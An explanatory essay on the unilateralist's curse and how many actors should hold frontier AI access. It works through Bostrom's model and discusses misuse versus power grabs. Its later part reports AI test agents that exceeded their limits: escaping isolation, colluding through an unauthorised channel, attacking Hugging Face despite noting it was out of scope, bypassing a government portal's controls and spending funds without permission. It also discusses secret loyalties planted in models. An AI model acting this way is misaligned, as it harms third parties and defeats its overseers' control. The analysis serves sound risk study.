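# The unilateralist's curse and how many actors should hold frontier AI access

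## What does it mean to hold frontier AI access, and what are the two dangers?

Frontier access is the ability to use the most capable AI systems, including versions that their developer has not released or that have fewer safeguards than the public version. People disagree about how many actors should have it. The argument for fewer is that every additional actor with a dangerous capability may do harm with it, by mistake or on purpose. Part of this problem is the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful initiative goes ahead too often because any one of several well-meaning actors can start it alone. The argument for more is that several independent actors with the same capability can stop any one of them from using it to seize power.

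### Keep, share or release

The American developer Anthropic faced this choice in the spring of 2026. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), ranked the model above "all but the most skilled humans" at this work and reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but outsiders mostly supported them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mozilla,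 which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new class of flaw.

A developer with a frontier model can keep it, share it with a few others or release it. Anthropic shared one with eleven partner organisations and more than forty others that maintain critical software. Each option puts different people in a position to do harm.

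When a developer withholds a model, its own staff can still use it. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. An employee could turn such a version on a target or pass it to a foreign government, and an intruder could steal it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* covers both possibilities and adds a third, that the model itself could escape. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that versions of its models without guardrails, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. OpenAI had not intended this, and MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*,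 blame badly designed testing procedures. They also point out that the harm came before any third party had access. The developer's own leaders are a further risk, because they would have a capability that nobody outside the company could match.

If the developer shares the model with a few partners, their employees also gain access, and a thief can target the partner with the weakest security. A partner could also secretly exploit the flaws it finds instead of fixing them. But partners who do fix flaws leave fewer for anyone else to attack. OpenBSD's maintainers, for example, had already patched the flaw in their system by the time Anthropic described it. Sharing also means that the developer's leaders are no longer the only people with the capability.

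Release gives criminals, foreign intelligence services, careless amateurs and every defender the developer overlooked access to the model. How much they can do with it depends on exactly what the developer releases.

### Levels of access

Most AI users have access through a monitored service with safeguards. They send requests to a model on computers that the provider controls, and the model's training and the provider's filters block the most dangerous answers. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what the provider can do at this level: monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model. A method that gets past a filter may therefore stop working once the provider updates it.

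Some users get the same service with reduced safeguards. For example, a security researcher testing whether a flaw is exploitable needs answers that a provider would refuse to a stranger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one design in which the provider runs two versions of a model, one with the dangerous capability and one without. Only users who have passed a review can reach the version with the capability, through a separate secured connection. Anthropic's announcement of 6 October 2026 describes three tiers of roughly this kind for security professionals. The provider can still monitor these users and revoke their access, but monitoring is difficult because searching for a flaw looks much the same whether the user means to patch it or exploit it. Protection therefore depends heavily on how well the provider vets users.

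An actor can also hold the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it and pass it on without permission. When a developer publishes the weights, the result is called an open-weight model, and its safeguards do not hold up well. Toh and Jain cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. That model is old and weak by present standards, so the experiment doesn't show what it would cost to do the same to a current one, but the method needs only the weights and some further training. Zhan and colleagues, whom Toh and Jain also cite, did something similar to a closed model whose provider let customers retrain it through a hosted service. A provider can notice such retraining and revoke access, but it can do neither once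 the weights are published, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after a release as irreversible. A thief with a private copy has the same freedom as someone who downloads a public one. Neither gets hardware with the weights, however, and a person who can run ten copies of a model is less dangerous than one who can run a million.

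Control over training is the highest level of access. Whoever has it can make a private version without safeguards, will have the next model before anyone else, and can shape what the model does for other people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a state, the main worry at this level is secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to advance one person's interests while appearing to serve the user. Forethought judged that inserting one into a prominent system undetected would be very difficult, but expected it to become easier as AI systems took over building their successors.

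A level of access that protects well against one of the two dangers can protect poorly against the other. A monitored service is the safest way to share a capability when the danger is harmful use, because the provider can switch it off. For the same reason, it gives customers little power over the provider. If the person trying to seize power runs the company that supplies the model, they may close the revocable accounts of fifty organisations on the day those organisations need them. A copy of the weights would still work that day, but nobody could take it back from a holder who abused it.

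### Who counts as a holder

A holder is a person or organisation that can decide by itself how to use frontier access. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American ships were dropping depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Firing it required the consent of both the captain and the political officer. Both consented, and the torpedo went unfired only because Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and persuaded the captain against it. Several men on the submarine knew how to fire the torpedo, but none of them, including the captain, was a holder in this sense, because none could decide alone to fire it.

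An organisation with thousands of employees can be one holder or a great many. If every use of the unguarded model needs a second person's approval and leaves a record that somebody reads, the organisation decides as a body. If any researcher can open a session with the "helpful only" version on a Sunday night and point it at a hospital, the organisation contains as many holders as it has such researchers. Usually the count depends on the act. Perhaps two hundred people at a company could misdirect the model for an afternoon, while a dozen could copy out its weights and three could order the training of a new version. (The figures are only for illustration.)

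How many people count as holding access also depends on the danger. A company researcher with access is one more person who could misuse it, but he can do much less to stop his own chief executive, who can take his access away. Forethought considered it likely that companies would restrict their strongest capabilities even among their own staff, that chief executives would demand unmonitored access for themselves, and that AI systems would replace many of the researchers who now need access. The number of people with access at a company could then fall from hundreds to one, with no change visible from outside. The extreme case is exclusive access, in which only one person or small group can use the strongest capabilities.

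Counting firms can be misleading in a similar way. Ten companies are ten nominal holders, but they are independent holders only if the choices and failures of each are unconnected with those of the rest. A government that can command all of them connects them. American practice in 2026 stops short of command. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House was asking leading developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. Early review does not by itself give officials control of a model, and the companies still make most of their own decisions. But Leicht, in *Locked Down*, sees a steady drift towards state control, with officials limiting access to trusted partners and intelligence agencies gaining influence over policy. He expects it to continue because states have absorbed every earlier technology that threatened their monopoly on force. His piece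 is commentary, and the drift could stop. If he is right, a list of American developers will overstate the number of independent holders by more each year.

How independent a set of holders is depends on the threat, so no single figure can measure it. If a head of state tries to take unlawful control and can order all ten companies to help or stand aside, the companies amount to one independent check at most, and perhaps none. If the head of one company tries it instead, the other nine companies and the government are all real obstacles.

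Holders can be connected through a shared developer as well as through governments. Organisations that all use one developer's model share whatever is wrong with it, whether a bug or a secret loyalty. Such a flaw can cause a common failure, which is an event that disables several holders' safeguards or their ability to resist at the same time. Fifty users of one model may be better protected than one user against a dishonest employee, since an honest colleague elsewhere might notice the attack, but they are hardly better protected against a fault that somebody trained into the model.

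### Misuse and power grabs

Misuse here means using a capability in a way that does large-scale harm, whether the user intended the harm or misjudged the consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of each. In 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. For misjudgement, they imagine a research team that publishes a model with biological skills to speed up medicine, although most other teams think the risk of weapons is too great, so the least worried team decides for everyone. The break-in at Hugging Face was also a misjudgement, though it did far less harm.

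This danger seems to be a reason to have few holders. One bad or mistaken decision is enough to cause harm, and the good behaviour of the other holders does not undo it. If one laboratory releases a pathogen, it is just as contagious even if twenty others were careful. Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, therefore seems simply to increase risk, because each new holder could make such a decision. The argument applies even if no holder is malicious, as long as they differ in judgement and can act alone.

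A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state or society by one person or a small group. Examples include a general who uses automated weapons to surround a parliament, or a president who uses AI systems to replace officials who would have refused his unlawful orders. The word "illegitimate" excludes a party that wins an election and a company that outsells its rivals. Power grabs are also misuse in the ordinary sense, and Hendrycks and colleagues call them "top-down" misuse, as opposed to the "bottom-up" misuse that citizens commit. This section treats the two separately because other people's access affects them differently. Someone planning a power grab has to overcome everyone who might resist, which is much easier if nobody else has comparable tools to detect the plan or fight back. A second, independent holder with equal capabilities may be enough to stop a power grab,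 but it can do far less about a pathogen that is already spreading.

So the danger of a power grab seems to be a reason to have several holders. But adding more isn't always better, since each newcomer might also attempt a power grab or join one. Researchers at Forethought want more sharing, but they would still keep military capabilities from wide circulation and give the strongest hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar tradeoff when they consider terrorism. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might reduce that risk, but it would also entrench those who hold it.

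The central question is how total risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe through either misuse or a power grab, changes with the number of holders. The best number need not lie somewhere in the middle, and adding holders does not always reduce one danger while increasing the other. If the second independent holder removes most of the danger of a power grab and each later one removes very little, the best number could be as low as two. If misuse is already likely with a handful of holders, the next hundred may add little to that risk, which weakens the case for stopping at a handful. If the holders all answer to one government or run one company's model, adding more could raise the risk of misuse without making a power grab any harder.

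## What is the unilateralist's curse?

Adding holders can increase the risk of harm even if every one of them means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this effect and gave it a simple mathematical form in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is the spread of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, but there were almost none in the wild until 1859, when a wealthy grazier called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and might provide "a touch of home". They went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Austin only had to rate the idea more highly than anyone else who could have carried it out. He wasn't malicious, and he needn't have been more foolish than the average landowner.

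### The model

Suppose that N agents can each start the same initiative alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and the result is the same whoever does. The initiative's true value to the common good is V*, which is positive if it would make the world better and negative if it would make the world worse. Nobody knows V*, so each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, and F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. All the agents want what is best for everyone, and each goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

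Now suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V* is negative. An agent correctly holds back if V* + d is zero or less, which means that d is no larger than −V*. The chance of that is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N agents hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If V* = −1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single agent wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. With ten equally careful agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 82.2%.

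| Number of agents | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

(The published paper has the chance at V* = −1 passing 50% with four agents. By its own formula, that takes five.)

As the number of agents grows, P approaches 100% unless the initiative is so bad that even the largest possible error couldn't make it look good. But P can rise slowly. At V* = −3, twenty agents start the initiative less than 3% of the time. So the curse mainly affects initiatives that sensible people disagree about. These can include catastrophes, because V* measures harm relative to the size of the errors. If experts' errors about a catastrophe are typically as large as its harm, its V* is −1, however many people it would kill.

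Adding agents who can each act alone makes a group more likely to carry out bad initiatives, but it also makes the group less likely to miss good ones. If an initiative is good, with V* = +1, a single agent wrongly rejects it 15.9% of the time. A group of five misses it only if all five make that mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

The table assumes that agents' errors are independent, and the curse is weaker when they are correlated. If all the agents made the same error, the chance that at least one goes ahead at V* = −1 would stay at 15.9% for any number of agents. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, at least one of five agents would go ahead about 41% of the time instead of 58%. AI developers who read the same research and hire from the same universities probably share many of their errors, so the curse should be weaker among ten of them than in the table. People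 who want many independent holders as a protection against power grabs face a tradeoff, because holders who think independently are also more likely to include one who badly misjudges a release.

### Why the highest estimate decides

The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem in auctions that economists call the winner's curse. Several bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner overpays. More bidders make this worse because it becomes more likely that somebody is badly wrong. The winning bidder loses only their own money, but a unilateralist's mistake affects everybody.

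The unilateralist's curse is compatible with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that a group's collective judgement improves as more people join, if each is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. For ten agents with the errors described above, the average estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.3, while the highest estimate will on average be 1.5 too high. Together the ten know far more than any one of them, but if each can act alone, the most optimistic member decides whether the group acts.

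The same problem arises in reverse if any one agent can stop an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect a member's interests, but a member that sincerely misjudges a good resolution can also block it. By the same calculation with the sign reversed, a good initiative with V* = +1 fails 57.8% of the time if any one of five agents can veto it. A rule that no developer may release a model without every other developer's consent would therefore prevent nearly all harmful releases but also block many useful ones.

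### How agents can escape it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who are acting for the common good and could start or stop something alone. Such people should become less willing to do so, by just enough that, if everyone in their position did the same, the group would no longer act too often (or too rarely). The principle doesn't specify how, but the paper describes three ways: sharing information, raising one's own standard for acting, and deferring to the group.

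Sharing information works best in the model. If four agents tell each other their estimates and act on the average, a harmful initiative with V* = −1 goes ahead 2.3% of the time instead of 49.9%. *Group size and common value public goods* provides some experimental support. Subjects contributed to a shared project, and communication led to more efficient choices. The benefit was greater in larger groups, even though their members misreported what they knew somewhat more often. Sharing information is harder with frontier AI because holders may not know who the other holders are, and a developer that has found a dangerous capability may be unable to explain its worries without describing the capability. People can also disagree after hearing all the same evidence.

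Agents who can't talk to each other can still raise their own standards for acting. An agent's decision changes the outcome only if nobody else goes ahead. So before acting, each agent should estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that all the others have considered it and declined. Careful bidders make the same correction at auctions by bidding less than their own estimate of an item's value.

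How large should the correction be? Bostrom and colleagues calculate it for a case in which good and bad initiatives are equally common. More precisely, V* itself comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and so do the errors. Every agent knows this, knows how many others there are, and acts only on estimates above the same threshold T. The best T is the one that maximises

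∫ V · p(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

where p(V) is how likely each value V is, and the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one agent goes ahead. For a single agent the best threshold is zero. It rises to 0.54 for two agents and about 1 for four. With two agents, then, an estimate of 0.54 is just good enough to cancel out the bad news that the other agent has declined.

These thresholds depend on the assumptions, so they aren't recommendations for any real decision. Needing to know N is a particular problem for frontier AI, because a laboratory can't tell how cautious to be if it doesn't know whether three or thirty others have made the same discovery. If some of those others ignore the rule, the laboratory's caution achieves much less.

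The remaining option is to leave the decision to somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that the agents keep their own opinions but do what the group decides. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, helps because it reduces the number of agents to one. Existing laws, professional customs and votes among those who could act are better options. In the model, majority voting comes close to the best possible result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

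The table compares these options for four agents, with the same assumptions about errors as before, and adds a rule that everyone must agree.

| Rule for four agents | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V* = +1) fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| One chosen agent decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
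| All share estimates and act on the average | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| All four must agree | 0.06% | 49.9% |

Deferring to the group raises the question of who belongs to it. A vote among those able to act leaves out everyone else the decision would affect. It also leaves out anyone who could have developed the capability but chose not to because it seemed too dangerous, which biases the vote. For example, a firm that stayed out of frontier AI for safety reasons would have no say in a vote among frontier developers. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a participant who wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that excluding such a participant may be fairer to the others and may encourage compliance, but exclusion wouldn't stop the participant from going ahead.

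### Would sensible agents make this mistake?

The curse arises only when agents act on their own estimates without considering what the others' restraint implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, accepts the mathematics but objects that discussions of the curse often omit this condition. On this view, the problem comes from a specific reasoning error, so it doesn't affect every group whose members can act alone.

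A footnote in the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a simpler version of the model. Each agent sees either a green light, meaning go ahead, or a red one, and a green light is right 75% of the time. Suppose that red lights are equally reliable, that good and bad initiatives are equally common, and that there are five agents, one of whom sees green. If the other four follow their own lights, this agent's choice matters only if all four have seen red. With four reds and one green, the odds are 27 to 1 that the initiative is harmful, so the agent should hold back despite the green light.

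But if every agent reasons like this, nobody ever acts. An agent who sees green then learns nothing from the others' inaction about which lights they saw, and so should trust the green light. Always ignoring a green light is therefore unstable, as is always acting on one. The stable solution is for each agent to act on a green light only some of the time, and less often as the group grows.

With fifteen agents, each should act on a green light about 15% of the time. A harmful initiative then goes ahead in 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone acts on every green light. Rationality therefore weakens the curse considerably, but it doesn't make up for the lack of communication. One agent deciding alone would let through only 25% of harmful initiatives and miss 25% of good ones, while the fifteen miss 18% of good ones. Averaged over both kinds of mistake, fifteen rational agents who can't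 communicate do slightly worse than one. They would do better if their evidence varied in strength, because they could then wait for a very strong signal, as in the threshold calculation.

The closest experimental evidence on whether real people reason this way comes from mock juries. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, any one juror can block a conviction, just as any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution. A juror who leans towards acquittal should notice that their own vote matters only if everyone else has voted guilty, and give weight to what the others seem to know. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that jurors who follow this logic may convict innocent people more often under a unanimity rule than under majority rule.

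Some people do reason like this, at least in part. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries than earlier work, found that jurors vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found strategic voting even when they gave subjects no explicit probabilities. In Ward's *Essays in Experimental Economics*, many subjects coped with most of the variations of the jury game but largely failed at one, perhaps because it required them to draw conclusions from a strategy that seemed counterintuitive. Group verdicts fit the theory less well. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

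Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, are more pessimistic. In their voting experiment, between 50% and 80% of subjects made the wrong choice, depending on how much feedback they received. Subjects mainly struggled to learn from an event that was only hypothetical. An earlier version of the paper, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012), reported that the mistake persisted even after subjects had gained experience and received hints about when their vote would be decisive.

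None of these experiments reproduced the 2016 model, and laboratory subjects playing for small sums may behave differently from a company's board. Still, the results suggest that it's unsafe to assume holders will correct for the curse without help. They also suggest that telling holders what others have decided could help, because people learn much more easily from real events than from imagined ones. A developer who hears that nine others considered a release and rejected it will probably take more notice than one who has to work out what their silence means.

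### The record of useful dissent

Another difficulty for the principle of conformity is that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored the views of their contemporaries. In their 2013 draft, they wrote that under the principle Galileo perhaps should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this implication "embarrassing" and left the example out of the published version.

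Part of their answer is that history may give a false impression, because people remember the dissidents who turned out to be right. They also suggest that past societies were so hostile to independent thinking that the curse partly corrected for that hostility. In the draft, they added luck as a third possibility. Centuries of independent scientific work might amount to one large bet on the benefits of science, which could have turned out well even if it was unwise. If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing it could make things worse unless that deference has faded, as they think it may have in science.

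Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argued that this deference persists. People conform by reflex, stay loyal to their friends, and lose money, jobs or their freedom if they defy authority. The post lists people who did a great deal of good by acting independently, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Hornbein accepted that caution is necessary in weapons technology and similar fields, but thought that the dangers there are already well understood and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem. Hornbein therefore concluded that anyone who wants to stop an initiative should identify the specific harm it would do, not appeal to a general rule against acting alone.

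Hornbein rejects the model's assumption that people go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. Suppose that social pressure already makes each of four agents hold back unless their estimate is above 1, which is the best threshold for four agents. If they then read about the curse and raise their threshold by another 1, the chance that a good initiative with V* = +1 fails to happen rises from 6% to 50%, while the chance that a harmful one goes ahead falls from about 9% to 0.5%. Whether the principle helps therefore depends on how cautious people already are and how many of them could act, which both vary from case to case. Hornbein's argument is much stronger for an employee who is thinking of leaking a model's weights than for a company that is thinking of releasing the model. The employee already has strong reasons to hesitate, since they face dismissal and possibly prison, while the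 company may gain customers and prestige by going first, which could push its threshold below zero.

Some readers who replied to *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* questioned whether the past is a good guide, arguing that modern technologies increasingly have worldwide effects that nobody can reverse. A habit of acting unilaterally that served people well for centuries could therefore fail badly once. Another reader answered that every generation could have made the same claim. History can't settle this, because a society that had made an irreversible mistake of this kind wouldn't be around to record it. But the worry applies only to initiatives whose effects can't be undone, and Hornbein is probably right about most others.

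The replies also included a warning against deferring to a majority without knowing how its members came to agree. If 90% of a population takes its opinion from one teacher, their agreement is worth little more than that teacher's opinion alone, and a smaller group of people who reached the opposite view independently may be better evidence.

### Whose common good?

The model also assumes that everyone who could act wants the same thing. Daniel Ellsberg's case shows what can go wrong if they don't. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the other people with clearance to read them presumably thought a leak would be wrong. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, the papers would have stayed secret.

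Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include a wider group, such as the American public, who might have supported the leak. That seems right, but it is hard to do because the public can't vote on documents it hasn't seen. In a footnote to the draft, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that insiders could ask themselves how outsiders would vote if they knew the contents. This relies on insiders to guess honestly, which is hard when the secrets concern their own conduct. One of Hornbein's readers pointed out that many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their silence was weak evidence that a leak would harm the public, so Ellsberg had little reason to defer to it.

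The draft also contains an objection that the published paper leaves out. In its example, mafia bosses have formed a cartel that any one of them could destroy by leaving. If they adopt the principle of conformity, each will hesitate to leave without the others' agreement, and the cartel will last longer. The principle doesn't strictly apply to the bosses because they aren't working for the common good, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that they might believe they are.

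This objection matters for frontier access because someone who exposes a power grab is also acting alone. A norm that discourages employees from releasing a dangerous model on their own judgement could also discourage them from revealing that their chief executive has ordered a secret version of it. The principle is safest if it covers only particular acts, such as publishing weights, and leaves people free to report wrongdoing to someone outside the group.

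### Where institutions already help

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agreed with the theory but doubted that it matters in most everyday situations. In the model, one person's decision leads directly to the outcome, whereas real institutions usually put other people in between. In Armstrong's example, a researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even if other researchers would not, because later stages of drug development exist to catch that problem. Similarly, most entrepreneurs are too optimistic about their own ideas, but society gains from letting them try. Even a method of cooling the planet that a single city might be able to afford would probably go through long international negotiations first.

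Armstrong therefore expected the curse to be dangerous when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new. Extreme disasters are so rare that institutions have little practice in preventing them. There is also little data, so experts depend on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, which means their errors are large. Armstrong's example was research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Its defenders relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. For weak regulation, he pointed to the addition of lead to petrol in the 1920s, when governments could not effectively control pollution. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would combine all three problems.

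How well Armstrong's reassurance applies to a frontier model depends on what the holder is deciding. A company that mistakenly gives customers too much freedom through a monitored service can still withdraw that freedom, so its decision resembles the malaria researcher's. The White House's early reviews add another check, at least for American developers that cooperate. But if publishing a model's weights turns out to be a mistake, no later stage can correct it. The same is true if an employee secretly copies the weights to a public website, and a review before release would not catch that.

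## Does each additional holder make misuse of AI more likely?

A new holder can cause large-scale harm in three ways. A well-meaning holder can misjudge an initiative and go ahead with it, which is the unilateralist's curse. A malicious holder can attack people. And any holder can lose control of its access if somebody steals it or the model does something nobody asked for. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, because one failure can cause the harm however well everyone else behaves.

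### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that n holders have access. Holder 1 has a chance p1 of causing large-scale harm in the coming year, by whichever route, holder 2 has a chance p2, and so on. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes harm follows in the same way as for the curse, from multiplying together everyone's chances of avoiding it:

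P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

The model of the curse is a special case in which each p is the chance that a well-meaning agent overrates a harmful initiative. The table gives P when all holders are equally risky.

| Number of holders | 0.1% each | 1% each | 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
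| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |

Each additional holder makes misuse more likely, but by less than the one before. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, the first adds 1 percentage point to the total risk, the tenth adds 0.91 and the hundredth adds 0.37. The hundredth makes a difference only if the other ninety-nine all avoid causing harm, which has a 37% chance. The increases shrink because the total risk is already high, so they are a poor reason to worry less about adding more holders.

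P is the right measure if a single event would be a catastrophe with no recovery. For harms that can recur, such as break-ins, the expected number of events matters more, and it keeps rising as holders are added. A hundred holders who each run a 1% annual risk cause one event a year on average, ten times as many as ten holders do. Risk also builds up over time. At the same annual risk, ten holders have a 63.4% chance of at least one event over ten years, the same as a hundred holders have in one year.

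Some holders are more likely to misuse AI than others, so who they are can matter more than how many there are. Nine holders with a 0.1% risk each and one with a 10% risk have a combined risk of 10.8%, higher than that of ten holders at 1% each. Without the 10% holder, the combined risk is 0.9%. About 105 holders at 0.1% would add as much risk as that one holder. A developer with sixty prospective partners should therefore focus more on identifying any dangerous ones than on cutting the list to fifty, if it can tell them apart.

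Each holder's p also combines the three routes, and a remedy for one may not reduce the others. Suppose a holder has a 0.5% chance of a harmful misjudgement, a 0.1% chance of attacking deliberately and a 0.4% chance of losing control, or about 1% in all. If a hundred such holders adopted a rule that eliminated every misjudgement, their combined risk would fall only from 63% to 39%, because deliberate attackers and thieves would not defer to the group.

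### Attacks, thefts and escapes

People have already used AI models for deliberate attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic said the model carried out most of the operation, with occasional human direction. The attackers had the access of an ordinary customer, so Anthropic could close their accounts.

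Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a later, wider campaign that the security firm GreyNoise reported in September 2026. The attackers used AI to exploit flaws in a print-management program and compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries, though in most cases they didn't gain control of the wider network. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent looking for its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. These attackers may not have needed the strongest models, in which case tighter limits on frontier access would not have stopped them.

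*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing the tokens that let customers use AI services. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes how malicious software that spread through programming tools in the spring of 2026 compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials. Stealing a few credentials falls far short of stealing a model, but each successful theft adds a holder whom nobody has vetted. Because thieves can target the partner with the weakest security, a careless partner can undo everyone else's precautions, while one with excellent security adds little to this danger.

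The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was carried out by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, not by an attacker in the usual sense. OpenAI wanted to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws, and it had set up tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks, and their main purpose seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would mark them. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope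 of their task, but they took part anyway.

METR's account is the most independent one available, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI had a chance to prevent this. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

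Hugging Face was not the only organisation affected. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected their websites. One agent bypassed the controls on an Australian government portal for health statistics and opened non-public files, though The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found among them. In October OpenAI disclosed seven more cases of misbehaviour. In one of them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026), a model spent someone else's test cryptocurrency. All of these incidents involved a single holder's models, so a world with only one frontier developer would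 still face this route to harm.

### When holders share a fault

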